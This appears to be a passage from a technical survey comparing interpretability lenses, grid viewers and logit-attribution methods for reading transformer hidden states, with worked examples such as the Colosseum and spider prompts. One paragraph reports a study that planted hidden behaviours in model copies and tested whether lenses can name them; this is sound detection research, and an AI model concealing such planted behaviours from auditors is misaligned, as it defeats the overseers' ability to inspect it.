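The vector in brackets is the token's direction at layer ℓ, and the logit measures how far the state points along it. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) include the gain when they compute these directions in *U-Space*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines them as the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, which omits the gain. A tool that omits the gain from its readouts may show the wrong token.

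### Derivatives or regression?

Nanda describes the tuned lens as a form of linear regression between states. It predicts the final state from the current one, so when the current state contains a concept, the prediction also includes everything the model usually infers from that concept. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) uses a derivative, which measures the effect of a very small increase in the concept. Nanda argues that this increase is too small to trigger further inferences, so the J-lens shows what the state currently contains.

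For example, suppose a single number *x* is 1 in texts about spiders and 0 in others, both kinds of text are equally common, and the later layers add 3 units of "eight" whenever *x* exceeds 0.5. A regression finds a slope of 3 and puts "eight" into the readout of every spider text. The derivative is 0 in both kinds of text because a tiny change to *x* doesn't cross the threshold, so the J-lens would leave "eight" out.

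The argument depends on how the states are distributed. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, August 2026), an analysis of the J-lens, proves that if the states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average derivative exactly equals the slope of the best linear regression. If *x* in the example had a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance, both slopes would be about 2.4, and the J-lens would also show "eight". The theorem concerns a regression onto the average of present and future final states, which is not quite what the tuned lens fits. Still, a derivative excludes later inferences only to the extent that states cluster away from the model's thresholds.

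Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the gap between the average derivative and the best regression shrinks towards the last layer, as does the part of the model's behaviour that no linear map can reproduce. They treat both as errors and use them to explain why the J-lens fails in early layers. According to Nanda, some of this gap is what makes the J-lens useful. Both views can be right, because predicting the final state and describing the current one are different goals.

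### Short horizons and sparse concepts

In the same analysis, Yan and colleagues used the squared size of each Jacobian to measure which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total, and that share shrank in later layers. The strongest pairs fell into two patterns. In the first, which they call short horizons, a state mainly affects the final state at its own position or the next few. In the second, which they link to sparse concepts, a few positions either influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

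If the remaining pairs are mostly noise, a lens fitted without them should improve. The team counted the cells of the grid in which a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens, across six kinds of task:

| Pairs of positions used | Cells showing the concept, on average |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 17.1 |
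| All except the same position | 15.0 |

Using the strongest fifth helped on all six tasks except questions that require several steps of recall. Using only a state's effect on its own position preserved about nine tenths of the full lens's count. This is hard to reconcile with the appendix result that later positions account for most of the advantage over the logit lens. However, the models and measures differ, and Yan and colleagues, who describe their work as unfinished, did not include the logit lens in the comparison. It is therefore unclear how much distant positions contribute to the J-lens. Its formula covers all later positions in a passage, but a few nearby ones may dominate the average.

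### How well the J-lens holds up

*J-Space* reports that the readouts are usually noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts the most informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. The range probably varies between models, so a tool should determine it for each model instead of reusing those figures.

Every entry in a readout is also a single token, a limit that the J-lens shares with the other two lenses. Llama-3.1 splits "Colosseum" into several tokens, so none of the lenses can list it as one entry. Nanda makes the same point about the number twenty-two in models that tokenize each digit separately. The possible entries therefore depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model, has single tokens for phrases that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Nanda's team found them in J-lens readouts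 of ambiguous text, for example at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line", shortly before "song" or "poem" appeared. Another model might represent the same thing without having a token for it.

Nanda's team fitted their Qwen lens on 25 prompts and tried to repeat the paper's tests. The tests with several languages and misspelled words succeeded, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to mistakes by his team or to a weaker model. He was persuaded that the J-lens beats the logit lens, but he expects many false positives and recommends using it to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them.

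*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, by a self-described beginner, reports a much worse result for the J-lens. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's final prediction on 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked it higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 changed little. Skipping more of the early positions improved the J-lens as much as twentyfold in the early layers, but not enough to beat the logit lens at any of them.

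The implementation passed two checks. It reproduced the logit lens exactly when given the identity matrix, and its derivatives matched the actual effects of small changes to the network. The main test measures next-token prediction, which the J-lens isn't meant for, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, but these facts don't explain why the J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead. The models' small size and age may explain the result, but until someone tests more small models, a good readout on a large Qwen or Claude model is weak evidence that the J-lens will work well in a browser tool that runs GPT-2.

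*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares lenses on a different task. The researchers planted hidden behaviours in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, extracted directions from the weight changes, and checked how highly each lens ranked a word that named the behaviour. The J-lens gave a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. But when the researchers combined the layers into one list, the J-lens rarely helped, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A word repeated down a whole column of a display can mislead a user in the same way.

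### Later variants and Patchscopes

Several variants still use one matrix per layer but estimate it differently. The R-lens, included in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, runs the model as usual but simplifies the derivatives, for example by treating the rescaling factor in each normalization as a constant. Its developers report cleaner readouts in early layers. The J++-lens also modifies the derivatives. It sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and weights the eight resulting matrices by how well they reveal known intermediate steps. The weighting requires labelled examples, which the plain J-lens does not need. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings of the hidden-behaviour tests.

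The template lens avoids the single-token limit by replacing the vocabulary with a list of about 13,000 words and phrases, such as "ice cream" and "New Zealand". Each entry has its own direction at every layer, and the lens ranks entries by the angle between that direction and the hidden state. It can find only entries on the list. So far, the collection offers this lens only for Qwen3.6-27B.

Patchscopes generalizes activation patching, as Lincroft and colleagues explain. The user inserts a state into a separate inspection prompt and lets the model decode it. For instance, the prompt might repeat several words in pairs, with the inserted state in place of the last word, so that the model continues by naming whatever the state represents. Patchscopes is not a lens in the sense used here, because it has no fixed rule for projecting a state. Its answer can be several tokens long, but it depends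 on the inspection prompt. Each state also takes at least one more run, so the full Colosseum grid on the 70B model takes at least 800. The objection to the tuned lens applies here too, since the layers that process the inserted state can add conclusions that were not in it.

### Which lens to use

Applying a fitted lens takes only one extra matrix multiplication per state, but a lens for a large model takes a lot of storage. For Llama-3.1-70B, either a tuned lens or a J-lens has about 5.4 billion numbers over 80 layers, which take up nearly 11 gigabytes at two bytes each. Someone also has to fit the lens, and a service that hosts many models needs a separate one for each.

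PatchLens keeps the raw logit lens partly for that reason. The logit lens also fits how Lincroft and colleagues explain the tool to non-expert users, who are told to imagine that the model had to make its prediction at the current layer. This explanation would be wrong for the J-lens, whose top token may be a word the model outputs three sentences later or not at all. The drawback of the logit lens is that the middle columns of the PatchLens grid are less dependable than the last ones.

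A tool that offers more than one lens should label each readout with the lens that produced it, because disagreements between lenses can be informative. If the tuned lens shows "eight" at a layer where the J-lens shows "spider", the hidden state probably makes the answer predictable before the model has computed it, though only an intervention can confirm that.

| | What it claims to measure | What must be fitted | Cost | When to prefer it |
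|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The output if all later layers added nothing | Nothing | One projection per state | Last layers, newly released models, teaching |
| Tuned lens | The final next-token prediction, estimated from the current state | A matrix and an offset per layer, by training | About 66 million tokens of training in the 2023 paper | Finding how early the final prediction can be inferred |
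| J-lens | What the state disposes the model to say now or later | A matrix per layer, from derivatives on unlabelled text | One backward pass per number in the state for each prompt, with 10 to 1,000 prompts | Intermediate steps in the middle layers of large models |
| R-lens | The same as the J-lens | The same, with simplified derivatives | Similar to the J-lens | Earlier layers, if a fitted one exists |
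| J++-lens | The same as the J-lens | Eight matrices per layer and their weights, using labelled tasks | More preparation, same cost per readout | When the J-lens repeats unrelated tokens |
| Template lens | Which listed word or phrase the state most resembles | A direction per phrase and layer | About 4.3 billion stored numbers for Qwen3.6-27B | Names and phrases longer than one token |
| Patchscopes | What the model writes when it decodes the state in another prompt | Nothing, but someone must design the prompt | At least one extra run per state | A close look at a few chosen states |

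## Reading a whole prompt on screen

Any lens produces far more output than a screen can show. On Llama-3.1-70B, the Colosseum prompt has 800 states after the embedding, and each readout ranks about 128,000 tokens, for a total of more than 100 million entries. Interface designers have to choose which entries to show first and how users can reach the rest.

### The grid

Most tools open with a grid that has one cell for each state. Lincroft and colleagues describe a convention in which each cell shows the top-ranked token and is shaded according to one number, such as the token's probability, its rank or the entropy of the readout. Clicking a cell usually opens the ranked list of tokens.

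The shading matters because the text looks the same whether the top token has a probability of 0.9 or 0.02. When a pale cell contains an odd word, the lens has often spread the probability over thousands of tokens, and the word then deserves little attention.

Tools lay out the layers in different directions. In PatchLens, each row is a token position and the layers run from left to right, so the model's own predictions are in the last column. The viewer that Gurnee and colleagues built for the J-lens has the layers in rows, with the model's output at the bottom. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) also puts the layers in rows, but with the output at the top. When switching tools, it helps to find the output first, to avoid reading the prediction's development backwards.

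Colours need the same care, because the browser demo of *LLM Microscope* uses one kind of heatmap for several measures. Red marks a strongly nonlinear layer in one mode, and in another it marks a layer whose omission makes the model's predictions worse.

### Three ways to cut the grid

A grid shows one token per state, and the user has to click to see the runners-up. A chart of a single position can instead list several tokens per layer. The two charts in *J-Space* do this for the end of the spider prompt, listing the top eight tokens at layers 15 to 30, with colours that show how far each token's logit is below the top token's. This view is best for finding out when a prediction forms and what it replaced. It can also show how a model interprets a single symbol. In an example from the code released with the J-lens (*jacobian lens*), the prompt contains a face drawn in keyboard characters,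 and the middle layers at the "^" show "nose", a word that is not in the prompt.

A user who reads across the positions at a single layer can see where in the text that layer holds a piece of information. On the Colosseum prompt, they would find that "Rome" is already readable at "um".

The remaining view shows the rank of one chosen token in every cell. It reveals tokens that come close to the top rank without ever reaching it, which the ordinary grid leaves out.

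Jay Alammar's Ecco (2021) made rank views easy to produce in a Python notebook. *LM Transparency Tool* (2024) cites it as an open-source library for explaining transformer models. Ecco's main rank view has a column for each generated token and a row for each layer, and each cell gives the rank of the token the model eventually chose. Another view follows several tokens of the user's choice at one position. Researchers were still using the main view years later. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), a study of fine-tuning language models as classifiers, has pages of Ecco's token rankings in its appendix. By itself, the main view shows only how the chosen token rose in rank. *Tokescope*, a newer browser demo, lets users pick a word in advance and watch its rank at every layer while the model writes.

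Rank tracking follows one exact token, and the tutorial *The Jacobian lens* warns that this covers only one form of a word. "Rome" with a leading space and "Rome" without one, for example, are separate vocabulary entries. A cell can therefore display one form while the heatmap for the other shows a poor rank there. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a chat-based demo, marks the leading space in its readouts so that users can copy the right form.

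### Changing what a cell displays

InTraVisTo gives users the most control over the grid. A cell normally shows the state after a whole layer, but users can switch to the state between the layer's two blocks or to the update from either block. They can colour cells by the top token's probability, by entropy, or by the relative size of an update. A vertical line separates the prompt from the text the model generated.

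Users also choose the decoder. Models such as Mistral and Llama have an embedding table $W_E$ that differs from $W_U$, and Brunello and colleagues found early layers easier to read with the former and late layers with the latter. Their default mixes the two in proportion to depth:

$$M_\ell = \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right) W_E + \frac{\ell}{L}\, W_U$$

The resulting columns are dark at both ends, with the input token at the bottom and the predicted token at the top. This pattern comes partly from the decoder. Halfway up, the decoder is an equal mix of both matrices, so an input word may appear in a middle cell because of the embedding table. InTraVisTo also makes the final normalization's trained gain optional, and without that gain the top row may not match the model's output.

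Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on an error Mistral-7B-Instruct made when asked to reverse the number 13843234. It produced 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping an 8 and a 3. In each column of the grid, the probabilities jumped sharply a few layers before the top. For the wrong digit, the jump came one layer later than for the correct ones, and the cells stayed paler. The team then switched the display to feed-forward updates and found an "8" in the fourth-last layer at the position where the model output "3". They suggest that the model had the right digit but failed to carry it upwards.

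That guess is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The model output an 8 one step later, so the update could have been an early trace of the next digit. To rule this out, a user would have to check how often a losing digit appears in feed-forward updates at positions where the model makes no mistake.

InTraVisTo's second display is a flow diagram, in which the width of each band represents how much one component contributed to the next. The software works backwards from the top and calculates an update's share as its length divided by the sum of its length and that of the state it joins. The feed-forward block with the "8" had 1.7% of the flow, while the others in its layer had at least 1.8%, a difference too small to explain the error. Length is also a crude measure, because a long update can leave the logit of the predicted token unchanged.

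### Pinned tokens

The J-lens viewer in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows three views of a prompt's readouts on one page. The left column contains the prompt, a table of top tokens for every layer and position, and a heatmap. Clicking a cell selects it and "pins" its top token. The heatmap then shows the rank of the pinned tokens in every cell, so users can see where else a token appears. The middle column lists the full readouts for the selected position at every layer, and the right column lists those for the selected layer at every position. Line charts plot each pinned token's rank across layers at the selected position and across positions at the selected layer.

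The example in the paper is a recording from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model. For open-weight models, the released code produces similar pages. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, also offers a J-lens page that needs no installation. Soon after the launch, its developers added ten models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. They provide ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama with 70 billion parameters. They demonstrate the page with a version of the spider prompt. Qwen answers it without writing out any reasoning, while "spiders" ranks first in the readout.

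*Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens* reports that the most informative entries in Qwen models are often Chinese tokens, so users should not skip entries they can't read, and an interface should not filter them out.

Long conversations make even a well-designed grid unwieldy. *Jacobian Lens Playground* instead starts with a single ranked list of tokens for the model's latest reply. A blue strip beside each token marks the layers where it appears. The list leaves out control markers and blank tokens. A switch changes the readouts from the J-lens to the logit lens, or to the difference between them. The list doesn't show positions, so users have to select a cell to find out where in the reply a token came up.

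### Fitting a large model on screen

PatchLens can display 8 to 12 layers at once, depending on window size, but Llama-3.1-405B has 126. Users can fold a band of layers into a narrow strip or set a layer step. With a step of 8, the 80 layers of the 70B model shrink to about ten columns. A token that ranks first only in folded layers then doesn't appear, so it makes sense to start with a large step and reduce it wherever the text changes between neighbouring columns.

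Arrows between the cells follow each token's residual stream along its row, from layer to layer. Lincroft and colleagues added them because beginners had trouble connecting a plain heatmap to the model. Attention also brings in information from other rows, so when the user clicks a cell, PatchLens highlights the states that cell could draw on. The interface calls this region the cone, and it extends upward to earlier positions and leftward to earlier layers. PatchLens also highlights the cell's own row and column, as in a spreadsheet, and dims all other cells but keeps them legible.

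For "um" at layer 40, the cone covers five positions and about 200 states, counting the embeddings. It contains none of the words "is in the city of", so if "Rome" appears in that readout, it must have come from "The Colosseum" and the model's weights. The cone shows only which states could have affected the readout, and most of those 200 may have contributed almost nothing.

### The final prediction

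A grid displays the top token of the last layer, but the software generating the text may choose another one. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this choice. The tool runs GPT-2 in the user's browser and displays the most likely next tokens with their probabilities, next to controls for temperature, top-k and top-p. Users can type their own text and watch the probabilities change. The tool does not project intermediate states.

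Temperature, written *T*, divides every logit *z* before the softmax:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v / T}}{\sum_w e^{z_w / T}}$$

People often describe temperature as a dial for creativity, and Cho and colleagues want users to see that it only sharpens or flattens the distribution. In the three-token example from earlier, with the state (6, 3) and no gain, it has this effect:

| Temperature | Paris | city | Rome |
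|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The order never changes, so greedy decoding picks Paris every time. Top-k sampling with *k* = 2 removes Rome and, at a temperature of 1, raises Paris to 0.65 and city to 0.35. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.5 leaves only Paris at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, Paris alone falls short of the threshold, so top-p sampling also keeps city.

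None of these settings affects the states for a given prompt, so the grid is the same at every temperature. Its last layer should match the probabilities at *T* = 1, before any tokens are discarded. A mismatch with a list computed at another temperature isn't a bug. The settings do affect everything after the first generated token, because the model processes whichever token the software picked. *Miru Tracer Jacobian-Lens Adapters* describes a workbench for exploring this, where users step through the generation one token at a time, with lens readouts available alongside the probabilities, and can undo a choice or replace it with a different token.

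### Preparing a prompt

A grid is easiest to read when the prompt continues with a single predictable token. Most ordinary text doesn't, and Lincroft and colleagues list three common problems.

If the prompt stops where a sentence could end, the model predicts punctuation. After "The Colosseum is in the city of Rome", the most likely token is a full stop or a comma, and the grid shows how the model arrived at that. Cutting the prompt just before the word of interest, such as "Rome", lets the reader see how the model predicts that word instead.

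If the answer has several tokens, the grid shows only the first. At a workshop Lincroft and colleagues held before building PatchLens, a participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Even "steward" is ambiguous, since it might be the first part of "stewardess". To see the rest of an answer, the user has to append the first token and run the model again.

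A space at the end of the prompt changes the tokens. The tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 3 usually attach a space to the word after it, so the model would normally produce " Rome" with the space included. If the user has already typed that space, it typically becomes its own token, and the model has to produce the next word without a space, which rarely happens in its training text. Two people who tested an early version of PatchLens lost confidence in it after such prompts gave misleading results. The developers then made the software clean up spaces before each run. If a tool doesn't do this, users need to see the tokens with their spaces visible.

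A prompt can avoid all three problems and still leave too many options open. "The Colosseum is" might continue with "a", "located" or "one", whereas "in the city of" leaves little except the name of a city. Another workshop participant wanted a rhyme and had to revise the prompt to get one, because the model at first gave a higher probability to a more common word that didn't rhyme. If the top token in the last layer has a low probability, the prompt probably needs more work.

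### Following "Rome" back through the layers

With the Colosseum prompt on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a reading in PatchLens takes five steps:

1. Check the tokens. The grid has ten rows, four of them for "Colosseum".
2. Read the last layer at the last position. It shows "Rome", so the model gives the expected answer.
3. Read the last layer at the other positions, because those predictions are the reference for their own rows.
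4. Go back along the row for "of" until "Rome" loses first place, then open the ranked lists to see how far down it goes. Note both the first layer where it leads and the layer from which it keeps the lead, because the two can differ.
5. Look for "Rome" in the rows above.

Step 5 leads to the cell for "um" at layer 40. In the cell's ranked list, PatchLens marks the model's output after the whole prompt in orange and the last layer's prediction at the selected position in green. As seen earlier, this cell's top ten include "Rome" but not the last layer's prediction, so "Rome" appears in orange and nothing is green. The colours let users see that the cell holds an answer for a later position, so they are less likely to mistake it for a failure of the lens.

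The reading suggests that the model retrieves "Rome" at the end of "Colosseum" and that attention later carries it to "of". Attention may instead carry only the building's identity, and the model may retrieve the city again at "of". Both explanations would produce the same cell at "um", and only an intervention can distinguish them.

### "Count to five and introspect deeply"

In this example from Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 receives the instruction in the heading and counts to five. Working backwards from the output would help little, because it would only show when each number becomes the top prediction. The interesting words in the J-lens readouts never appear in the output, so the user has to look for them in the middle layers and pin them there.

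Some of the pinned tokens name the task as counting or show how far the count has got, such as "halfway" and "done". The others relate to the second half of the instruction, such as "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness", which all rank near the top of the readouts. In the last few layers, the next output token replaces these words.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the introspection words as concepts the model holds in response to the instruction while it does a separate task. But the prompt contains the word "introspect", so the readouts may partly reflect related vocabulary. "Halfway" and "done" are stronger evidence because they appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Still, users pin words after seeing them, and with so many readouts, a few fitting words could appear by chance.

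Two further prompts would help. With "Count to five" alone, the introspection words should drop in rank. With "Count to ten", "halfway" should peak around five instead of three if it tracks progress.

### What a typical trajectory looks like

Users can judge a single trajectory better if they know what trajectories normally look like. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, published in October 2025 and revised in March 2026, traces predictions through four open models with the tuned lens. The researchers cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top token at every layer.

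Early layers mostly predict frequent tokens. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text, but they account for more than 75% of the top-ranked predictions after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B and about a third after the last. The share of tokens outside the thousand most frequent starts at around 10% and roughly quadruples. Almost 80% of the first-layer predictions from the ten most frequent tokens change by the last layer, as do nearly all of those from the rarest group. A "the" in the first columns of a tuned-lens display is therefore normal and a poor guide to the final prediction.

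The layer at which the eventual output first takes the lead depends on the kind of token. These are approximate averages for two models with 32 layers each:

| Token that the model outputs | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 | 20 |
| Fact that fits in one token | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer fact | 25 | 25 |

The later tokens of an answer take fewer layers to predict. When Pythia recalled a three-token fact, such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. These figures cover only correct answers. Longer correct answers took more layers than short ones, but this pattern disappeared when the models recalled a wrong fact.

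On multiple-choice questions, the answer letters rise to the top of the readout in the first half of the layers, and the model chooses between them in the second half. Pythia's middle layers tend to favour A whatever the question, so an "A" halfway through the grid is poor evidence that the model has settled on A. Similarly, when Pythia classifies reviews as positive or negative, "positive" leads on average until the last layer.

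The frequent-tokens pattern does not appear with the logit lens. On the same models, the logit lens mostly shows rare tokens in the early layers, probably because it cannot decode those states and almost all of the vocabulary is rare. The early guesses may therefore come from the tuned lens rather than the model, since the tuned lens would predict common words if a state contained nothing useful. The researchers tested for such a bias in two ways. They found that the tuned lens gives frequent tokens about the same average probability as the model's output does, but a lens without any information would do that too. They also trained a new lens in which "the" counted for only a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers, which is better evidence that this prediction comes from the states themselves.

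"Rome" is a factual answer that fits in one token. If the proportions in the table held for the 80 layers of the 70B model, "Rome" would become the top prediction at "of" somewhere between layers 38 and 50. PatchLens uses the logit lens, which often shows a prediction later than the tuned lens does, so it would not be unusual for "Rome" to first appear well after layer 50.

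## Tracing a prediction to attention heads and feed-forward neurons

A user can follow "Rome" back along the row for "of" to find the layer where it becomes the top prediction. In Llama-3.1-70B, that layer contains 64 attention heads and a feed-forward block with 28,672 neurons, and the grid doesn't show which of them caused the change. Some tools assign each head or neuron a share of the change, which is possible because the final state is the sum of the embedding and all the updates.

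### Splitting the logits

Multiplying a sum of vectors by $W_U$ gives the same scores as multiplying each vector separately and adding the results. The final normalization complicates this, because its divisor depends on all the updates together. Direct logit attribution takes that divisor from the actual run and treats it as a constant. If some part of the model adds the vector Δ to the residual stream, its contribution to the logit of token *w* is

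$$\frac{u_w \cdot (G\,\Delta)}{\operatorname{rms}(h_L)}$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row in $W_U$ and *G* holds the gains. The contributions of the embedding and all the updates add up to the token's logit. In a model with full layer normalization, the offset's share comes on top and belongs to no layer.

In the three-token example, the last state (6, 3) is the sum of the earlier state (1, 3) and the update (5, 0), and its root mean square is 4.74. Without a gain, the logits split like this:

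| Part | Paris | Rome | city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier state (1, 3) | 0.42 | 1.26 | 0.84 |
| Update (5, 0) | 2.11 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Last state (6, 3) | 2.53 | 1.26 | 1.90 |

The update supplies most of the logit for Paris and none of the logit for Rome. The earlier state's row differs from its logit-lens readout, where Rome had a logit of 2.68, because the lens divides by the earlier state's own root mean square of 2.24. A tool that explains a change between two cells in the middle of a grid should divide both the earlier state and the update by the later state's root mean square.

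*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, gives a formula that normalizes each update separately. The contributions then no longer sum to the correct total. Paris would get 0.89 from the earlier state and 2.83 from the update, which makes 3.72 instead of 2.53. Shrinking the update to a hundredth of its length would leave its contribution at 2.83, so tiny updates would look as important as large ones.

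*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses the correct version to study why a model sometimes produces a word that the prompt forbids. On the prompts with the strongest pull towards the word, the feed-forward block in layer 27 added 12.4 to the word's logit when the model failed and 9.7 when it succeeded. Attention in the same layer lowered the logit by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The feed-forward block thus accounts for 2.7 of the 3.1-logit difference between failures and successes in that layer. Without the prohibition, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups.

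### What the fixed scale leaves out

Without the update (5, 0), the state would still be (1, 3) and Rome's logit would be 2.68 instead of 1.26. The update therefore lowers Rome's logit by 1.42, although the table lists its contribution as 0. This happens because the update makes the state longer, so the normalization shrinks everything that was already there. The update changes Paris's lead over Rome by 3.05, but the attribution assigns it only 2.11.

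Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. They computed each head's true direct effect by subtracting its output from the last state and running the final normalization again. Over 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, the attributions were off by 49% of the average effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). They measured only the effect on the correct token's logit. Comparisons between two tokens may be more accurate, because an error that shifts all logits equally doesn't change any probability. Even in the example, though, the comparison is off by almost a third.

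The same team also removed the cause of the error by replacing the divisor in each normalization layer with a constant, one layer at a time, and continuing to train the model to recover lost performance. In the resulting version of GPT-2 Small, attribution and true direct effect agreed exactly. Its loss on web text was 0.07 higher than that of a copy that kept normalization and had the same extra training. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the changed model as a stand-in for the original.

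A tool for ordinary models can at least show how much the attribution misses. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares normal runs of GPT-2 XL with runs in which some heads are disabled. It uses the normal run's scale for both and reports whatever the contributions don't explain as a separate term.

### Attention weight and contribution

A head's output is a sum with one term for each position it attends to. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this to attribute a prediction to single heads and, within each head, to groups of source tokens. For the Colosseum prompt, a tool can therefore calculate how much a given head contributes to the logit for "Rome" at the token "of" by attending to the token "um".

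Many displays show attention weights. These show how much each position counts in a head's weighted average, but not what the head adds to the residual stream. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates the difference with a question whose answer, "Yuki", has to be inferred from a phrase about the Eiffel Tower. One head puts a weight of 0.30 on the phrase and contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while another puts only 0.08 on it and contributes 1.3.

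They tested both ways of choosing heads on questions of this kind, hidden in texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. In Qwen3-8B, they disabled the top 50 heads on each list by replacing their queries with average queries. Disabling the heads chosen by contribution lowered the score for overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0. Disabling those chosen by the best existing method, which relies on attention, lowered it only to 0.292.

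Because the two methods also differed in other ways, the team tested their own method with attention weights in place of contributions, which lowered the score to 0.148. Selecting heads by contribution found more important heads than selecting by attention weight on three of six models, and about equally important ones on two. On Gemma-3-27B, attention weights did better once the list reached 20 heads. Contribution is usually the better guide, but there is little benefit in hiding attention weights from a tool's users.

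Disabling heads that add to the answer's logit lowers that logit almost by definition, so the test looks circular. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled heads that contributed strongly to the answer but mainly from irrelevant parts of the text, and the score barely changed. Their lists of heads are more reliable for groups than for individual heads. Only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten by activation patching (explained in the next section).

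### Value vectors

A feed-forward block splits up in a similar way. Its first matrix has a key vector $k_i$ for each neuron, and its second has a value vector $v_i$. The key determines how strongly the neuron fires on the block's input *x*, and the neuron then adds its value vector in that proportion:

$$f = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here *g* is the block's nonlinear function. The coefficient $m_i$ depends on the text, but the value vectors are fixed after training. Each has the same width as a state, so a tool can project it onto the vocabulary without a prompt. Llama-3.1-70B has about 2.3 million value vectors.

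In the three-token example, suppose the update (5, 0) comes from two neurons. The first has the value vector (3, 1) and a coefficient of 2, and the second has (−1, −2) and a coefficient of 1. The first adds 2.53 to Paris and 0.84 to Rome, and the second subtracts 0.42 from Paris and 0.84 from Rome. The table shows zero for Rome because the two contributions to it cancel.

A neuron with a negative coefficient lowers the scores of the tokens at the top of its value vector's list. In GPT-2, negative coefficients are common but small, because the nonlinear function never returns a value below about −0.17. Llama's feed-forward blocks multiply two numbers to get each coefficient, and the product can be strongly negative. If a tool lists only a neuron's top tokens, users could then think the neuron raised those tokens' scores when it lowered them.

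### LM-Debugger

LM-Debugger (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) was the first interactive tool built around value vectors. It has one screen for following a single prediction and another for searching the whole model.

On the first screen, the user enters a prompt and gets a layer-by-layer trace. For each layer, it lists the top tokens before and after the feed-forward block and the ten value vectors with the largest coefficients. Each vector has a label, such as L17D4005, that gives its layer and neuron, and its coefficient appears next to the label. Clicking a vector shows the tokens it promotes, and users can give it a custom name.

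The demonstration follows the prompt "This book is for" through a GPT-2 model with 24 layers. The next word could state a purpose, such as "reading", or a kind of person, such as "beginners". These are some of the entries:

| Layer | Before the feed-forward block | After the feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | example, the, instance, purposes | example, the, instance, all |
| 10 | the, sale, example, a | the, sale, a, example |
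| 15 | sale, the, anyone, use | sale, anyone, the, ages |
| 20 | beginners, anyone, adults, sale | anyone, beginners, adults, readers |

Tokens that name purposes dominate the list up to layer 11, and "sale" stays at the top until layer 18. Geva and colleagues find the same shift in the value vectors, from "instance" in layer 2 to "users" and "people" in layers 18 and 20. The match is weaker than they suggest, since one of their examples of the purpose sense is a layer-12 vector that promotes "buyers". The trace also leaves out attention. Within each block in the table, the list changes by at most one token, and most of the shift happens between rows, so attention may have contributed much of it.

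A panel below the trace allows interventions: the user adds the label of any value vector and turns that vector on or off. Turning it off sets its coefficient to zero, and turning it on raises its coefficient to the largest in that layer. The setting then applies to every token the model generates.

The second screen helps users find vectors worth changing. LM-Debugger stores the top tokens of every value vector as a small document that users can search by keyword. It also groups similar vectors into clusters. For any vector, it shows a random sample of vectors from the same cluster and a word cloud of the tokens that the cluster promotes.

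This search was first used to change a predicted occupation. After "My wife is working as a", GPT-2 ranked "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress" highest. A search for "software", "developer" and "engineer" found two vectors with a coherent theme, L10D3141 and L17D115. With both turned on, the top tokens became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". The two vectors make up about 0.002% of the model's vectors.

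The second use was to control the tone of restaurant reviews. The team searched for words such as "superb" and "boring", picked one positive and one negative vector from the results, and added similar vectors from their clusters to make two sets of five or six. GPT-2 then continued the openings of real reviews. It continued "Service in this place is" with "a good place to make the right efforts to make" under the positive set, and with "a waste of a bunch of crap that is too" under the negative set.

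Geva and colleagues say the intervention clearly succeeded in every example, but their table shows only four openings, and the sentences lose much of their sense. One of the negative continuations reads "too far for us to get lost. We were", which is barely negative. The team did not score tone or fluency across a larger set.

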